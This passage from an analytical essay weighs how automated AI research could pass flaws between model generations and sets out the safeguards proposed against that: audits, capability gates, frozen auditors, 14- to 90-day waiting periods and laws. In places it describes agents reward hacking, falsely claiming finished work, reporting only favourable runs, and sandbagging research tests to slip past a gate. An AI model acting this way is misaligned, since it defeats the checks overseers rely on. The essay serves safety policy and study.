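Chen and colleagues reply that their own problem is comparatively safe to automate, because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible reviewer, determines whether a fix works. That seems right, and it means the argument doesn't apply to much routine alignment work. But someone still has to judge whether the benchmark adequately represents the fault. The agents that optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark had an objective score throughout, and their fix still failed on two related tests.

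### How many flaws would build up

A simple model shows how these routes could combine over several generations. Let $F_n$ be the number of flaws in generation $n$. A share $\rho$ (rho) of them passes to the next model, training adds $m$ new ones, and the company catches and removes a share $c$ of the total:

$$F_{n+1} = (1-c)(\rho F_n + m)$$

Suppose every flaw passes on ($\rho = 1$), each round of training adds 10, and the first model has none. If the company catches half, the next generations have 5, 7.5 and 8.75 flaws, and the number settles at 10. If it catches a tenth, they have 9, 17 and 24. There are about 59 after ten generations, and the number finally settles at 90. More generally, it settles at

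$$F^{*} = \frac{(1-c)\,m}{1-(1-c)\rho}$$

as long as $(1-c)\rho$ is below 1. That product does for flaws what the loop gain does for capability. At 1 or more, flaws keep accumulating.

| Share passed on, $\rho$ | A tenth caught | Half caught | Nine tenths caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | No limit | 20 | 1.2 |

The value of $\rho$ can exceed 1 because reinforcement learning can enlarge an inherited trait. $F$ is then better read as the total severity of the flaws than as a count. With $\rho$ at 1.5, a company has to catch more than a third of the flaws in every generation to keep the total from growing without limit. Reinforcement learning that penalises a flaw pushes $\rho$ below 1, and then even poor auditing keeps the total fairly low.

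These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured $c$ or $\rho$ for a real sequence of AI models. The formula's most misleading assumption is probably that all flaws are equally easy to catch. Suppose each generation adds 10 new flaws, one of each kind, and the company catches eight of the kinds 90% of the time and never catches the other two. The average catch rate is 72%, from which the formula predicts a total of about 4 flaws. But the two kinds that are never caught accumulate, so after ten generations the total is about 21 and still rising. A high average catch rate is therefore weak reassurance if the same kinds of flaw escape every time.

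### Why auditors from the same family may catch less

An auditor that resembles the agent is likely to miss the same sorts of flaws as the agent. Bowkis and colleagues note that shared weights, data and training make AI systems' errors more alike. In the August study, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the monitor that approved their code was the same model. In the audits of the small models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge.

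Suppose two auditors each catch half of all flaws. If their misses are independent, together they catch 75%. With $\rho$ at 1 and 10 new flaws per generation, the total then settles at 3.3. If both miss the same half, the second auditor adds nothing and the total settles at 10.

The overlap is most harmful for the agent's own flaws, which are also the ones it is most likely to put into the data. The overlap is not complete, since Claude confirmed 39 cases of cheating by copies of itself. It is harder to find out how many cases Claude missed, because that requires an independent auditor or deliberately planted flaws.

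The share of flaws caught can also fall over time. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising whatever a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect.

### The case for improvement down the generations

Flaws don't have to pile up in the model. If each generation is a better auditor than the last, $c$ rises, and catching nine tenths of flaws instead of half lowers the total from 10 to 1.1. Good traits can also pass on through the same routes as bad ones. An AI model that admits its failed experiments will write training examples in which assistants admit failure, and it will probably report more of what it finds in an audit.

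Some evidence suggests that training a model to behave well in some cases also improves its behaviour in others. OpenAI researchers reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction in realistic scenarios improved results on several alignment benchmarks. OpenAI did not release the details of its data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, wrote their own data and trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B on it for 100 steps. The model's behaviour improved in subjects that the training had not covered and on separate alignment benchmarks, and it better resisted prompts that pushed it to play a bad character. The same training had much less effect on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

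In *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) tested what models would do if they could edit the documents that set out their guiding principles. Every model added rules to be more honest and to protect people from harm more diligently. Each also put the wellbeing of users and society above that of the company that created it.

Such edits could matter because companies use these documents in training. Rewriting answers to fit Claude's constitution accounted for most of the improvement in Kutasov and colleagues' work on blackmail. Naam's result is also some evidence that a model wouldn't use the opportunity mainly to loosen its own rules. But a model may not follow the rules it writes. Developers have trained these models to speak well of honesty, and a reward-seeker that guessed what its readers wanted would make the same edits.

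*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a small experiment in which a model with 2 billion parameters graded its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and was trained for 600 steps using those grades as rewards. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, yet each produced a somewhat different model. Some models professed love for the universe, one sounded like a party loyalist, and others began to write strings of hyphenated nonsense or say that their own answers deserved full marks.

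Zhong calls this a toy project, and a frontier model might be steadier. The set-up also lacked a written set of principles like the one Naam's models worked from, so small accidental preferences could compound. A company could look for the same kind of drift by training several successors from one starting point and checking whether they turn out alike.

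## Limits built into the training pipeline

A company can limit its agents by deciding which parts of the training recipe they may change, what they can see while they work, and who checks their results before those reach the next model. Chen and colleagues used most of the available limits in their August 2026 study. Their main aim was to make sure the measured gains were real, not to slow recursive self-improvement, but a company could put the same limits on agents that train its next model.

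### What the agent may change

Under the tightest limit, the agent supplies only training data. The company controls the objective, the reward signal and the training program, so the agent can influence the successor only through examples that a person can read. When Claude Sonnet 5 trained the Opus 4.8 checkpoint this way, it used about 2,400 examples. At one minute each, a person could read them all in a working week. Reading Tülu 3's 300,000 preference pairs at that pace would take more than two years.

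Chen and colleagues allowed changes only to the training data for Sonnet 5, to keep each attempt cheap and fast, and the resulting model still came close to the released model's audit score. The restriction hurt results much more on the small sycophancy model, where agents that could build their own examples closed only 4.5% of the headroom. Under a stricter rule that allowed only unmodified public datasets, agents closed 6.0%. Unrestricted agents did far better, partly because they could change the training objective. In 74% of their methods, they also pushed the model's internal activity away from flattery, typically to create a less flattering teacher for the model to imitate.

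Each of these figures comes from a single run, so the gap between 4.5% and 6.0% is probably due to chance. If the two rules perform alike, a company could adopt the stricter one with little loss in performance. An agent that only selects public text can't pass on habits through its own writing, though it could still pass on a bias through the text it chooses.

Letting agents change only the training data does little to slow the capability loop. In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026) fixed the model and training settings and let agents choose the mathematics examples to train on. With several attempts at each problem, the resulting model solved an average of 65.6% of problems on four held-out benchmarks, compared with 59.7% for a model trained on a random selection of examples.

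A ban on distillation, like the one in the August study, prevents another way of influencing the successor. For a company training its strongest model, the ban on copying the agent matters most, because it keeps the agent's habits from entering the training data directly. Agents can work well under such a ban, as they did in the August study and in the work of Zhou and colleagues.

However, agents can easily get around the ban by accident. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 76–87% of the public data in each agent's first mixture came from a single dataset, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, whose answers, as its name suggests, came from other models. Training the target model on its own answers, the usual substitute in the August study, is also risky because training a model to be consistent can reinforce its existing misaligned tendencies. The ban would also rule out some of the best alignment work so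 far, including Anthropic's fix for blackmail, for which Claude wrote much of the data.

The third limit is a cap on computing, which was 30 minutes in the August study's main experiments. This cap kept the agents from making large changes to a model in one step. It also almost entirely ruled out some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, which only two of the 1,601 methods mainly relied on. Agents under this cap can't find fixes that need long training. But a cap makes methods easier to compare, which is why Srikanth and colleagues gave every version of their agent the same budget.

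Capping what an agent can spend on each method doesn't limit its total spending, because it can try hundreds of methods. A cap on total spending would have to be tight to reduce the gains much. Zhou and colleagues' agents raised their model's score from 16 to about 60 with the first \$2,400 and by another six points with about \$8,000 more, so a quarter of the budget would have kept nearly nine tenths of the gain.

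### Keeping the tests out of reach

Hidden tests make it harder for a false gain to pass the last step before adoption, though they don't slow the agent down. In the August study, the held-out questions were stored under a separate user account that the agents had no permission to read, and the evaluator returned only overall scores.

Isolating a test from the agents protects it less once its results start to influence the work. Ding and colleagues never return held-out results to their agents, and they point out that if such a result guides a later revision, the revision needs a fresh test. Supplying fresh tests would be hard over many generations. Each time a company rejects a recipe because of a hidden test and sends its agents back to work, the test influences the next recipe a little, even if no agent ever sees a question. Chen and colleagues had a mild version of this problem because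 they used held-out scores to decide which of the leading methods to audit. For that choice, they treat only the Petri audit as a true test.

The main burden is continually supplying new tests. Before admitting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 model answers to check that the labels were right and that the questions drew out the fault. Tests also become too easy as models improve.

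Repeating a measurement takes few resources and adds protection against lucky scores. Zhou and colleagues' agents retested 23 of their best models, and for 19 of them the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. The difference averaged only 0.4 points, but that is enough to matter when a company is choosing between similar recipes.

### Written methods and independent review

Before training, each agent in the August study had to write a short paper that explained why its method should work, cited at least five earlier works, and described the training objective, data and settings. The system then locked the paper and later published it unchanged alongside the score, so the agent couldn't invent a justification after seeing which method happened to do well.

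One monitor checked the code against the rules, and another checked that the code did what the paper described. Any edit after approval sent the method back for review, and the evaluator scored only approved code.

The papers also make human review possible, but only for a few methods, because reading all 1,601 at 15 minutes each would take about 400 hours. The papers on the best methods, which a company would most want to read, may also be the hardest to follow, because the agents' methods grew more complex during a run and the best ones tended to come late. Chen and colleagues didn't try a run without the papers, so it is unclear how much the papers helped.

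Code review checks the agent's work before it enters training. In the August study, the reviewer was the same model as the agents, so it probably shared their blind spots. A model from another developer should share fewer of them, but the company would have to show its training code to a competitor's model. Companies can also check the work while it is under way by monitoring their internal training runs.

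Review can slow strong agents down. Earlier versions of Zhou and colleagues' system required a form for every recipe and an approval for every experiment, and in their experience this held back stronger agents more than it helped them. Chen and colleagues' agents made steady progress even though every method needed approval. Chen's reviewers checked whether a method followed the rules and matched its description, not whether it was a good idea, which may be why the reviews did less harm.

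### Human approval before production

A person can decide whether the agent's recipe goes into production, and so whether its work reaches the successor at all. Ding and colleagues leave this decision to a human researcher, who reviews the final strategy and its held-out results. People can notice problems that benchmarks miss. Huang and colleagues report that in RSI Arena, the model with the best score on AIME 2026, a competition mathematics exam, came eighth out of ten in human ratings.

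Automatic checks cannot yet fully replace human review. *Infinity Machine* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that completed three projects without human approval. In each, one agent chose a problem and wrote a program to score solutions. The system tested that program on cases with known answers, a second agent tried to fool it, and a third checked the final result without seeing the program. In one of the three projects, the program gave worse solutions higher scores, and none of the checks caught the error.

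Human approval of a training recipe helps only if a reviewer's doubts can stop a release, and even then it doesn't show that the recipe is sound. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update even though some expert testers had doubts about it. The workload is modest if people approve only the recipes that go into production. A company that releases a few models a year could spend several days on each decision.

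### A capability gate with two sides

The August study's capability gate rejects methods that lower general ability but not methods that raise research ability. That was reasonable for the study because its small target models would never take over the agents' job. In a production loop, though, a method could pass every check and make the successor a much better researcher without anyone deciding to allow it.

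A two-sided gate would check whether a new training recipe raises or lowers research ability. The company would give the same research tasks to models trained with the current and new recipes. It would reject the new recipe if ability had clearly fallen and hold it for review if ability had clearly risen. In the growth models, this limits the factor $a$, the effect of a better recipe on research ability.

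Santhanalakshmi Ganesan's system has a gate of this kind for changes to its own prompts and tools. A program that the agents can't edit rejects a change if scores fall by more than 0.03 or the cost rises by more than half. If scores rise by more than 0.3, the program holds the change for a person to review. The system tried once to adopt a playbook it had written for itself, and the gate rejected it on cost, so there is little evidence about how well the 0.3 limit works.

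A gate that reacts to small changes needs a large test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the number of questions needed to detect a difference $\delta$ between two models, A and B, that answer the same questions:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\omega^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_A^2}{K} + \dfrac{\sigma_B^2}{K}\right)}{\delta^2}$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 set a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The term $\omega^2$ measures how much the true gap between the models varies from question to question. Each $\sigma^2$ measures how much a model's score on one question varies between attempts, and $K$ is the number of attempts.

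In Miller's illustration, $\omega^2$ is 1/9 and each $\sigma^2$ is 1/6. With one attempt per question, the terms in brackets sum to 4/9, and detecting a 3-point change takes $7.84 \times 0.444 / 0.03^2$, or about 3,900 questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb, based on real results, that the terms in brackets sum to about $p(1-p)$ for two models with accuracy near $p$. This is 0.25 when the models get half the questions right.

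| Assumption | Questions needed for a 3-point change |
|---|---|
| Miller's illustration, one attempt per question | 3,900 |
| Wang's rule at 50% accuracy, one attempt | 2,200 |
| Miller's illustration, average of ten attempts | 1,260 |
| Miller's illustration, no randomness in the answers | 970 |

If the company blocked only recipes with a proven gain in ability, tests with 200 or 300 questions, as in the August study, would miss most 3-point gains. The company could instead pass a recipe only when the test shows that ability has changed by less than 3 points either way. By Wang's rule, no recipe could then pass a 200-question test, because the margin of error is about 6 points. With about 2,400 questions, a recipe with no real effect would pass 80% of the time.

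Research tasks take much more compute to run than questions. If each task takes ten processor-hours, 2,200 tasks use 22,000 hours per model, or 44,000 for the pair. That is nearly three times the processor time available to one of the August study's week-long runs. A large company could run this comparison once per release, but not for every method its agents propose. If it used a few dozen tasks instead, even the error bars could mislead. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that standard error bars are unreliable on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items.

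The company would also need to compare every new model with the same early one. If it compared each model only with its predecessor and allowed gains of up to 3 points without a review, research ability could rise by 30 points over ten generations without triggering one.

Laboratories have no incentive to discard such gains. Many want AI that is better at research, and a company that discarded the gains would fall behind rivals that kept them. A strict upper limit would also reject some of the best alignment work, such as a recipe that stops an agent from hiding failed experiments.

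Holding a recipe for review partly addresses this objection, because the company can still adopt the recipe after checking that its auditors and safeguards suit a more capable model. If the company always approves eventually, the gate only delays adoption and shows that the loop is getting stronger. A reward-seeking agent could also learn to avoid the delay by training successors to deliberately do badly on the research test.

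### An older model as the researcher

A company can have an older model keep designing the training recipes instead of giving that job to the successor. This weakens the loop even if the company never tests for research gains, because a successor that is better at research has no effect on the next recipe. People also know more about an older model, because its faults have had longer to show up in use.

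The best evidence that this can work is again Sonnet 5's training of the Opus 4.8 checkpoint, but the two models were only 2 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models have recently gained about 29 points a year on the company's own version of the index. If the two scales are similar, the experiment tested a gap of less than a month's progress. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* notes that plans in which each model helps to align the next rely on the gap staying small. If the trusted researcher were a year-old model, the gap would be far wider, and there seems to be no published test of a gap that size.

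Going back even one version, from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 4.7, would lower the result on PostTrainBench by a fifth. Older models aren't necessarily better behaved either, since Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often claimed to have finished work they hadn't.

### The same auditor in every generation

Freezing one model as the auditor makes it easier to notice when flaws build up. If the auditor changes with every generation, a better audit score could mean either that the new model behaves better or that the new auditor is more lenient. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that constraints verified for one evaluator may fail after that evaluator is revised, and argues that standards of behaviour must be testable independently of whatever is under revision. A frozen auditor also can't inherit a flaw from the models it audits.

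Chen and colleagues did something similar within a single generation, since they audited their small models with an older model than the one their agents ran on.

Over many generations, a frozen auditor would fall behind the models it audits. It might not understand the work of a much more capable model, or might write scenarios that such a model easily recognises as tests. It would also miss the same kinds of flaw every time, and those flaws accumulate fastest.

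A company could keep the frozen auditor and add a newer one. Both would score the same models for at least one generation before the company relied on the newer auditor, and people would read the transcripts where the two disagreed. This roughly doubles the cost of auditing, but it keeps a fixed standard while making use of the newer model's skill.

### Gaps that Chen and colleagues concede

Some faults have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Rare faults are especially hard to detect. The audits of the two larger open models used 548 conversations each. A fault that appears in one conversation in 10,000 would have about a 5% chance of appearing in an audit that size. Raising the chance to 95% would take around 30,000 conversations. In a product that handles a million conversations a day, the same fault would appear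 about 100 times daily.

Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which faults will appear next, using the record of earlier generations. They also want a tool that turns a few examples of a new fault into a realistic test. Both ideas depend on the next fault resembling an earlier one, or on somebody having noticed it.

Faults that emerge slowly take long runs to measure. The agents in the main experiments could try hundreds of ideas because each took only about an hour to train and test. A fault that appears only after three days of independent work won't show up in a 48-hour run. Chen and colleagues propose forecasting which methods will work before starting long runs, and looking for short tests that predict long-term behaviour. But an agent could learn to satisfy a short test without fixing the slow fault, so the company would still need some long runs.

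The agents have also put only fairly mild pressure on the safeguards so far. Chen and colleagues accept that a more reward-seeking agent could strain them much more, for example by reporting only its most favourable runs. They suggest testing the safeguards against simulated misaligned AI, and training agents so that their written reasoning reveals more of what they are doing. They also propose having automated researchers search for better safeguards. That could work well while the agents are mostly honest, but it would mean that they help design the limits on their own work.

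## Company rules and proposed laws

A company can also limit how soon a new model starts helping to build the next one. Anthropic adopted such a rule on 30 November 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that imposes a longer delay. Both restrict capability research but not safety research, so somebody has to decide which one an agent is doing when it edits preference data or repairs a reward model.

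### Fourteen days without the newest model

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström quotes Anthropic's pledge not to use a frontier-advancing model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" in the first 14 days after training it. The pledge does not restrict other work, so safety research can start on the first day. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calls the wait an experiment and a small first step. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), he says Anthropic may lengthen it, and that even a limited delay prevents a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately.

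Older models continue capability research during the 14-day wait, so the company loses only the extra speed of the new model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, the old model does in 14 days what the new one would have done in 11.7, and the company loses 2.3 days. If the new model would double the speed, the company loses seven days.

Under the wait, a model must be 14 days old before it can help build a more capable one, so a chain in which each model improves the next can have at most 26 links a year. This limit hardly matters while generations take months. It would matter a great deal if they took days, because Ord showed that growth can run away by a fixed date only if the time per generation keeps shrinking towards zero. The wait does little to the loop gain, however, since each generation's improvement can be as large as before, only later.

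### The longer wait that Amodei wants in law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines possible US legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which no company could use a significantly more capable frontier model to enhance the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. A 60-day wait would allow six rounds a year of models improving their successors, and a 90-day wait would allow four.

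Amodei argues that recursive self-improvement covers a wide range of activities. AI companies have for years used models to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code that filters data, and this worries nobody. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build its own, without humans intervening or understanding the process. Amodei thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that any company would be unwise to let it. The law therefore needs to draw a line somewhere between the two, and a waiting period does this without anyone having to define how much automation is too much.

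Amodei (2026) made his broader case in an earlier essay from September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of models. If companies spent the time on alignment, he argued, an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive or manipulate anyone to a significant degree and researchers could therefore learn little about those dangers from them.

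Others have proposed stricter designs. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) prefers a rule under which a developer would file a hash (a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights) with an auditor, then use the model only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, perhaps 10 at first and later up to 90. The developer could keep training the model during this period, because a ban on training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. The auditor could release one named model early to deal with an emergency. The post also cites a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that only models trained at least nine months ago should do or assist AI research. At Anthropic's recent pace, such a model would be about 22 index points behind the newest one, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 was only 2 points behind the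 model it trained.

### Three places to draw the line

These proposals draw the line differently. Anthropic's pledge depends on what the research is "aimed at". Amodei's legal version bars using a model "to enhance the capabilities" of later ones, which a regulator could read as a matter of purpose or of effect. The rule in annawang's post depends on where a company uses the model. Simplified versions show how much the choice matters for alignment training:

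- **Purpose rule:** during the wait, the new model may not do work whose aim is a more capable successor.
- **Effect rule:** the new model may do any work, but the company can't adopt a result before the wait ends if tests show that it raises the successor's research ability.
- **Pipeline rule:** nothing that the new model writes, scores or designs may enter a successor's training until the wait ends. It may audit other models and monitor their training.

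| What the new model does | Purpose rule | Effect rule | Pipeline rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites preference data to reduce flattery | Allowed | Probably allowed | Blocked |
| Repairs a reward model that overrates confident wrong answers | Depends on the stated aim | Probably blocked | Blocked, apart from diagnosis |
| Removes cheating from practice on coding tasks | Allowed | Blocked if it works well | Reports allowed, filtering blocked |

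The pipeline rule blocks the flattery repair because the edited pairs are training data, even though nobody would call the repair capability research and it probably does little for the successor's research ability. The new model could still test the successor for flattery and report to staff which questions the successor fails.

The reward model is harder to classify. Suppose it gives high scores to confident but wrong answers about programming, and the agent retrains it to score correct answers higher. A team could honestly describe this as making the successor less overconfident or as making it a better programmer, and the change to the reward model would be the same. Under a purpose rule, the classification would depend on which description the team chose. Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment was similarly hard to classify, since the company hoped that a good alignment method would also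 produce better research agents.

The rules disagree most about reward hacking. Suppose an agent reads the records of a reinforcement learning run, finds the attempts that passed by copying a published fix, and removes them. The purpose rule allows this work because reducing cheating is a standard alignment goal. But the work may also greatly improve capability, because cheating can stall real progress, as *Countdown-Code* suggests. An effect rule would then block it. The pipeline rule lets the agent tell staff about the cheating but not decide which attempts earn a reward, because its judgement would then be part of the reward signal.

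A purpose rule is easy to follow but hard to enforce, because much of this work has two purposes. Staff could get around the rule without lying, and an outside evaluator would have to judge their intentions. An effect rule comes closest to what matters for the capability loop, but the company learns the effect only after training a model. To finish a 44,000-hour comparison of research ability within 14 days, the company would need about 130 processors running continuously, on top of those used for training. It could do this for a few large changes but not for hundreds of small ones.

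A pipeline rule would be the easiest for outsiders to check, because a company can record which model wrote each file. But it has a large loophole. A researcher could ask the new model what is wrong with the reward model and type in the fix by hand. The new model could also spend the 14 days working out capability improvements on small test models, so that they would be ready to enter the pipeline on the fifteenth. A company could close much of this loophole by also applying the purpose rule.

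One objection to the pipeline rule is that it blocks most alignment training. A 14-day block does little harm, because an older model can do the work in the meantime, as Sonnet 5 did on the Opus 4.8 checkpoint. The harm could be serious if the block lasted 90 days or the gap between the models were bigger.

All three rules also need a test for which models count as new. If a company released many small updates, each might seem too small to count as an advance on the one before. The proposal by annawang compares each model with the last one that completed its wait, so small updates add up until one of them starts a new wait.

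### Thresholds for automated research

Waiting periods are recent, but the largest companies already had thresholds for how much AI may speed up their research before they need stronger safeguards. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy of July 2026 when overall progress in capabilities is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research, not to more computing power or other inputs.

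OpenAI set two levels for self-improvement in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers, relative to 2024, as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be achieving a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

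Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also has two levels. A model reaches the lower level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the higher level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

Doubling the pace of AI progress would meet Anthropic's threshold for speed but fall well short of the fivefold pace that OpenAI's "Critical" level requires. Google DeepMind uses the word "substantially" and gives no number. All of these thresholds concern AI research in general, so a company could cross them without any contribution from alignment recipes. An alignment loop that made each successor slightly less honest without changing the pace of progress would not cross them.

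### The dispute over a factor of two

METR has reviewed Anthropic's use of such thresholds twice. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had a section on an updated threshold for automated AI research.

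The August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which the central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

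In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra reports that in the same week, Anthropic told investors in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic already has.

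Some of the disagreement may come from comparing different things. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes the August claim as concerning how fast the work would go without AI. The July threshold compares present progress with past progress. If METR's guesses are right, progress would be twice as fast as before, but it would be 1.2 times as fast even without AI. AI would therefore be multiplying the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, which is less than double.

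The ratio also depends on the baseline. METR's baseline period may have been slow for Anthropic, whereas the threshold uses the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, a ratio of 1.9 becomes about 1.6. METR's "plausible" therefore seems better supported than Cotra's firmer conclusion, at least on the public evidence. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so a company shouldn't be reassured by a result just below the threshold.

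Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from settling the matter. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on commercial grounds.

### How much time the delays would gain

Häggström finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He writes that if AI takes six more generations to pass beyond human control, and all progress stops during each wait, the waits delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He regards both assumptions as generous to Anthropic.

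Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, drop the assumption that progress stops during the wait. Research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. Using the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model, they found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. If the delay grew in proportion, a 90-day wait would add about 190 days, roughly half the low end of Amodei's "year or two". These figures depend on the forecasting model, and the delay would be longer if each generation were a bigger leap over the last. But for this proposal alone to delay superintelligence by a year, the waiting period would have to be much longer or the model badly wrong.

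Anthropic also delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then, and that Amodei says no incident prompted it. The delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by less than six weeks, because any research that continues in the meantime would let Anthropic start the run with better methods. The better argument for the delay may be that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

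Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small, which is the AI Futures Project's main objection. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible to make time to negotiate one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes the strategy behind the voluntary steps. Amodei hopes Anthropic's example will pull other companies towards better practices, which he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz replies that this top is "still woefully inadequate", and that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead the way there.

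Amodei answers that stopping the development of AI is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build it first and because it has great benefits. He would like companies to wait longer than 14 days, but, as Häggström complains, Anthropic won't without a guarantee that its rivals will too. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Conitzer describes. A law could change that by making all companies wait. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes the same competitive pressure and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

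The critics are right that the delays are short, and Amodei doesn't claim otherwise. He and the critics disagree more about whether a company that believes the danger is this serious may continue while it waits for others to agree. Häggström thinks such a company should unconditionally take any chance to delay.

### Whether waiting could cost safety

If automated researchers can fix alignment faults quickly and cheaply, holding back the best ones might leave their successors less safe. Amodei himself describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" for alignment, and the most capable models may well be the most useful.

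Whether a wait reduces safety depends partly on what else it slows. Suppose a company would reach a dangerous level of capability in 300 days, and its agents would do 1,000 units of alignment research by then. If a wait makes both take a tenth longer, the company gets there after 330 days with the same 1,000 units, plus 30 more days of work by people. But a rival that doesn't wait still gets there on day 300, and any alignment recipes it might have borrowed arrive later. The objection that waiting reduces safety is therefore stronger against a company waiting alone than against a law that covers everyone. The objection also depends on automated alignment research working, and Lifland calls the companies' plans for using AI to accelerate safety research "nebulous".

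Exempting safety work avoids most of the rule's drawbacks but creates a new one. Developers know least about a model's flaws in its first two weeks, yet the exemption would let the model start writing preference data for its successor immediately, as long as the purpose is safety. If the model has an undetected tendency to flatter or to please graders, alignment training is one of the most direct ways to pass that tendency on. For this kind of work, annawang's narrower exception for safety testing looks safer. Staff could spend the two weeks auditing the new model while an older one prepared the data.

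### Laws that already apply

No law in force seems to require a waiting period or limit how much AI can contribute to training its successor. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closest. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. They must also send California summaries of their assessments of those internal risks. A developer that violates its framework can face a civil penalty. If Anthropic wrote the 14-day wait into its framework, California could enforce it, though the company could later amend the framework if it published its reasons.

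The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An accompanying voluntary code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider. But the Act exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market, so it is unclear how far the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally to build the next one.

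The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that regulators should target the closed loop, which he considers more important and more tractable to regulate than the amount of computing a model uses. He doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, because people still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks, and he considers this human bottleneck essential for staying in control. A law based on this idea would have to define how much human involvement keeps the loop open. If agents wrote all the preference data and designed every reward signal, a company could still technically keep a person in the process by having one employee approve each training recipe, even if that employee had never rejected any.
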